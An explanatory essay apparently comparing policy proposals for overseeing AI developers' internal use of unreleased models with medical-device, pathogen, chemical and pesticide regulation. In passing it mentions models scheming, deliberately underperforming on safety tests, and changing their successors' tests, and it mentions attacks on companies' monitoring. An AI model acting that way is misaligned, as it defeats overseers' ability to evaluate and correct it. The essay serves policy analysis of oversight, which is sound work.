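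The research model is more capable than anything on sale and has no earlier safety case, so its developer would have to submit a full report. With a 14-day deadline, engineers might use the model for two weeks before the regulator read the argument for its safety. The proposal would therefore require the developer to notify the regulator promptly, but not to wait for an answer.

The guide handles small changes fairly well because its second question compares the system with the last report. Permission to edit the successor's tests increases the opportunity for harm, so it should trigger an update within two weeks. But the guide also says that a minor change, such as adding a single tool, does not by itself bring a system into scope. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could call every change minor and wait for the quarterly report.

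Maheshwari and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain any missing evidence. A company might report how its spending on running research models compares with its researchers' salaries, or how a model behaved when it seemed to have an unmonitored chance to misbehave. Details of access controls and staff vetting would go in a confidential annex because a malicious employee could use them. Under the guide, companies would also consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

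The closest condition for hospitals is the technical file, though a hospital normally sends it only on request. For its safety standard, the guide calls for the developer to show that internal use does not add meaningfully to the risk from AI that is already public. This standard focuses on new risk, but it loosens whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, whereas the requirements in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation do not depend on how safe other hospitals' devices are.

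### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose into four categories and consider what could go wrong with each. Their proposal covers any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as AI research or training, even if customers can use it too. This is broader than the usual meaning of internal deployment, and it closes a gap, because a released model with special permissions inside the company can do things that customers' copies can't.

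| Category | Example of a question | Main risk of answering | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Reveals research plans and may spur competitors to speed up | Give rounded figures, or publish after a delay |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training code does a human expert review? | Reveals how the company works and may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give details to auditors |
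| Safety measures | How has the company tried to defeat its own monitoring? | Shows an attacker where the gaps are | Publish a redacted version and share the rest securely |
| Governance | Who can use the models, and for what? | Gives the company a reason not to examine itself too closely | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

A developer would report after any significant change in its internal use, or every 90 days if that came sooner. For companies that object to the full list, Charnock and colleagues choose four questions that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden. One is about expert review of changes to the training code. Of all the proposals, this question comes closest to addressing the weak point in the running example, because an honest answer would reveal that some of the research model's changes pass only automatic checks.

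In Washington, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has made a similar proposal. It wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That would cover the research model by definition.

The medical counterpart is the information an authority can request about a hospital device's design, performance and incidents. The authority can also inspect the hospital, but outsiders would have trouble checking an AI developer's answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since a false answer about a secret model is unlikely to come to light unless something goes badly wrong, and the developer might expect to have a better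 model by then.

Outside checks are possible, though. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR later assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues cite both cases. The companies took part voluntarily, so they could decline next time.

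Kwon and Casper describe ways a law could require such checks. Developers could hand over the evaluation data behind their summaries, or keep continuous records of every change to a system for officials to inspect. In the example of the thirteen updates, an inspector could see from a log of permissions when the model gained access to its successor's tests. But the regulator would need technical staff to understand the log, and would have to compete with the companies it oversees to hire them.

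### A board to approve internal use

Stix and colleagues propose measures that companies would carry out themselves. A developer would extend its safety framework to internal use and require tests before staff could work with a model. The most important tests would look for scheming, because a model that hides its aims could also deliberately underperform on the other tests and make their results worthless. A separate internal usage policy would set out which employees and which other AI systems could use the model, and for what purposes.

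Two new groups would apply these rules. An Internal Deployment Team of the company's own staff would run the tests and implement the restrictions. It would report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, preferably made up of independent experts. The board would decide whether the company could use the model internally, and it could review daily use, audit permissions and ask outside experts for advice. It would also describe the model's abilities to selected government agencies before internal use began. For the most capable models, government officials might serve as the board.

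Much of this resembles the hospital's quality management system, which has to state who may change the module and who approves a new version. The board would also have to approve a model before people outside the project first used it, which Article 5(5) does not require. In the running example, the board would consider the research model before engineers relied on it. Stix and colleagues also suggest limiting how much critical code a model may write by itself, which would directly limit unreviewed changes.

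But nothing would oblige the company to obey its board. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board is only as strong as its ability to resist being overruled or disbanded, and they cite the fate of OpenAI's earlier board. They hope governments will reward cooperation with benefits such as secure energy supplies or help protecting data centres. A company in a close race might accept that arrangement and still resent a board that delayed its best model for a month.

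The plan would expose fewer trade secrets than most of the others, because outside experts could work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. The public would learn little beyond the general rules. Stix and colleagues prefer this, partly because they worry that publishing details would intensify the race between developers.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid most disputes about models by regulating the companies that make them. Their sample wording covers a company if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company would have to disclose at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found, and how it had looked for them. Between these regular disclosures, it might also have to disclose any major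 decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

Such a law would apply whenever the company made a significant decision, regardless of whether the thirteenth version of the research model counts as a new model. Letting a model edit its successor's tests would probably qualify. The company could still argue that this was an ordinary engineering choice, so some of the old dispute over what counts as a new model would continue as a dispute over which decisions are significant.

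Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The intensive-care module is more like the drug, since it changes only when the data team changes it. The research model is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on who can use it, what else it connects to and how well the company guards against insiders.

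A law based on research spending would also cover companies that spend heavily but release nothing. California's duties for large developers depend partly on revenue above $500 million, so they might not apply to a company that spends billions on internal models but sells almost nothing.

Companies might try to avoid the rules by dividing their spending among several subsidiaries. American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the tactic would be obvious in an industry with so few companies. They worry more that the law would miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop. One advantage of the proposal is that it would concentrate the government's few experts on a handful of firms and leave start-ups alone.

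The closest medical counterpart is American laboratory certification under CLIA, which examines the laboratory and its procedures rather than each test it develops. Useless tests such as OvaSure reached patients under that system. This suggests that regulation of AI companies would also need requirements for particular models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme allows.

Any of these laws also needs penalties that companies take seriously. Kwon and Casper list fines proportional to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal model. A regulator could also bar a company from releasing products until its internal use complied. That would strongly deter a company with hundreds of millions of customers, but not one that planned to release nothing.

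### Pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

All the proposals so far let internal use begin without a public official's approval, unless the government supplies the overseeing board. Some American laws are stricter, and Stix and colleagues prefer them as precedents to the rules for medical devices. They chose pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides from the seven fields they reviewed because accidents in those three most resemble the fast, widespread and irreversible ones they fear from AI.

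Stix and colleagues also chose cases in which people could use a dangerous product before its sale and the government oversaw that use. This is a sensible way to find models for a new law, but examples chosen this way cannot show that such oversight is normal. The hospital exemption would have been a poor fit for their list because it lets a hospital begin use on its own authority. The table compares the exemption with the American rules as Stix and colleagues describe them.

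| Activity | What must happen first | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing or using a listed pathogen or toxin | Plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and a security check by the Attorney General | Department of Health and Human Services | The holder must be registered, whatever its purpose |
| Research on a new chemical | The maker assesses health risks and informs everyone who may be exposed | The maker | Only as much as the research reasonably needs |
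| Test marketing of a new chemical | The maker shows that there is no unreasonable risk | Environmental Protection Agency | Stated maximum quantity and number of people |
| Testing a new pesticide | The maker submits earlier results on toxicity and environmental effects | Environmental Protection Agency | Conditions of the permit |
| Using an in-house device on patients in the EU | The hospital meets Article 5(5) and publishes a declaration | The hospital | One legal entity and no industrial scale |

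The rule for chemical research resembles the hospital exemption more than a permit. A company that plans to make a new chemical for commercial purposes must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency. Small quantities made for research are exempt under certain conditions, and the company judges the risk itself. The exemption ends if the company uses any of the chemical for another commercial purpose. By analogy, the research model might stay exempt while it only ran experiments, but not once the company's products relied on code the model wrote.

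The duty to inform people who may be exposed also has a parallel in Stix and colleagues' proposal to give staff a description of a model's abilities and dangers before they use it. An engineer who connects the model to a new system would then know what it might do there.

### A permit to possess and an exemption for use

The pathogen rule differs most from the hospital's. A laboratory that wants to keep the Ebola virus in a freezer needs a certificate even if it doesn't plan to use or sell the virus. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would need a permit simply for having the research model, whether or not the model had been deployed or had reached a market, and however much staff used it. Possessing the model without a permit would itself be an offence, which would give the company a reason to come forward. That would help with the circular problem, though officials would still have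 to detect any developer that didn't.

Officials can list the Ebola virus because they already know it is dangerous. A developer must train and test a model to learn what it can do, and by then the developer already possesses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous properties are hardest to identify during training, which is also when they are likely to arise. A permit for possession would therefore have to depend on a forecast, probably based on planned computing power, which is a flawed measure.

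A permit for one fixed version would also be out of date within a week. If an agency took thirty days to approve each change, the research model's thirteen updates would take more than a year. The rules for test marketing suggest a better design, in which the permit sets limits and the holder is free to act within them. An AI permit could specify how much computing power the model may use, how many people may work with it and which systems it may change. The weekly training could then continue, but the developer would have to apply again before letting the model edit its successor's tests. Of all the schemes, this one would most reliably have stopped the developer in the running example at the dangerous step, if the developer obeyed the permit and the agency understood the application.

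A conditional exemption can let a bad tool run until somebody notices the problem, as might happen with the intensive-care module if its data team had never tested it. But a permit requirement delays good tools while officials review them. If a safety researcher needs an unreleased model to study how it deceives people, a delay of several months could mean the model is obsolete before the study begins. An agency short of experts might also approve every application, giving developers official endorsements they hadn't earned.

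According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, AI changes so quickly that a rule made before there is enough evidence may lock in an ineffective policy, while waiting for evidence may leave society exposed. California has chosen to collect information first, and the report notes that New York and Illinois have done the same.

Lawmakers were growing impatient with that approach by the end of 2026. Leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after the reports of alarm inside Anthropic and OpenAI (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Senate negotiators had already drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. If the government could block a model only when its developer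 released it, that power would not cover the research model, and the state duties that now apply to the model could also end.
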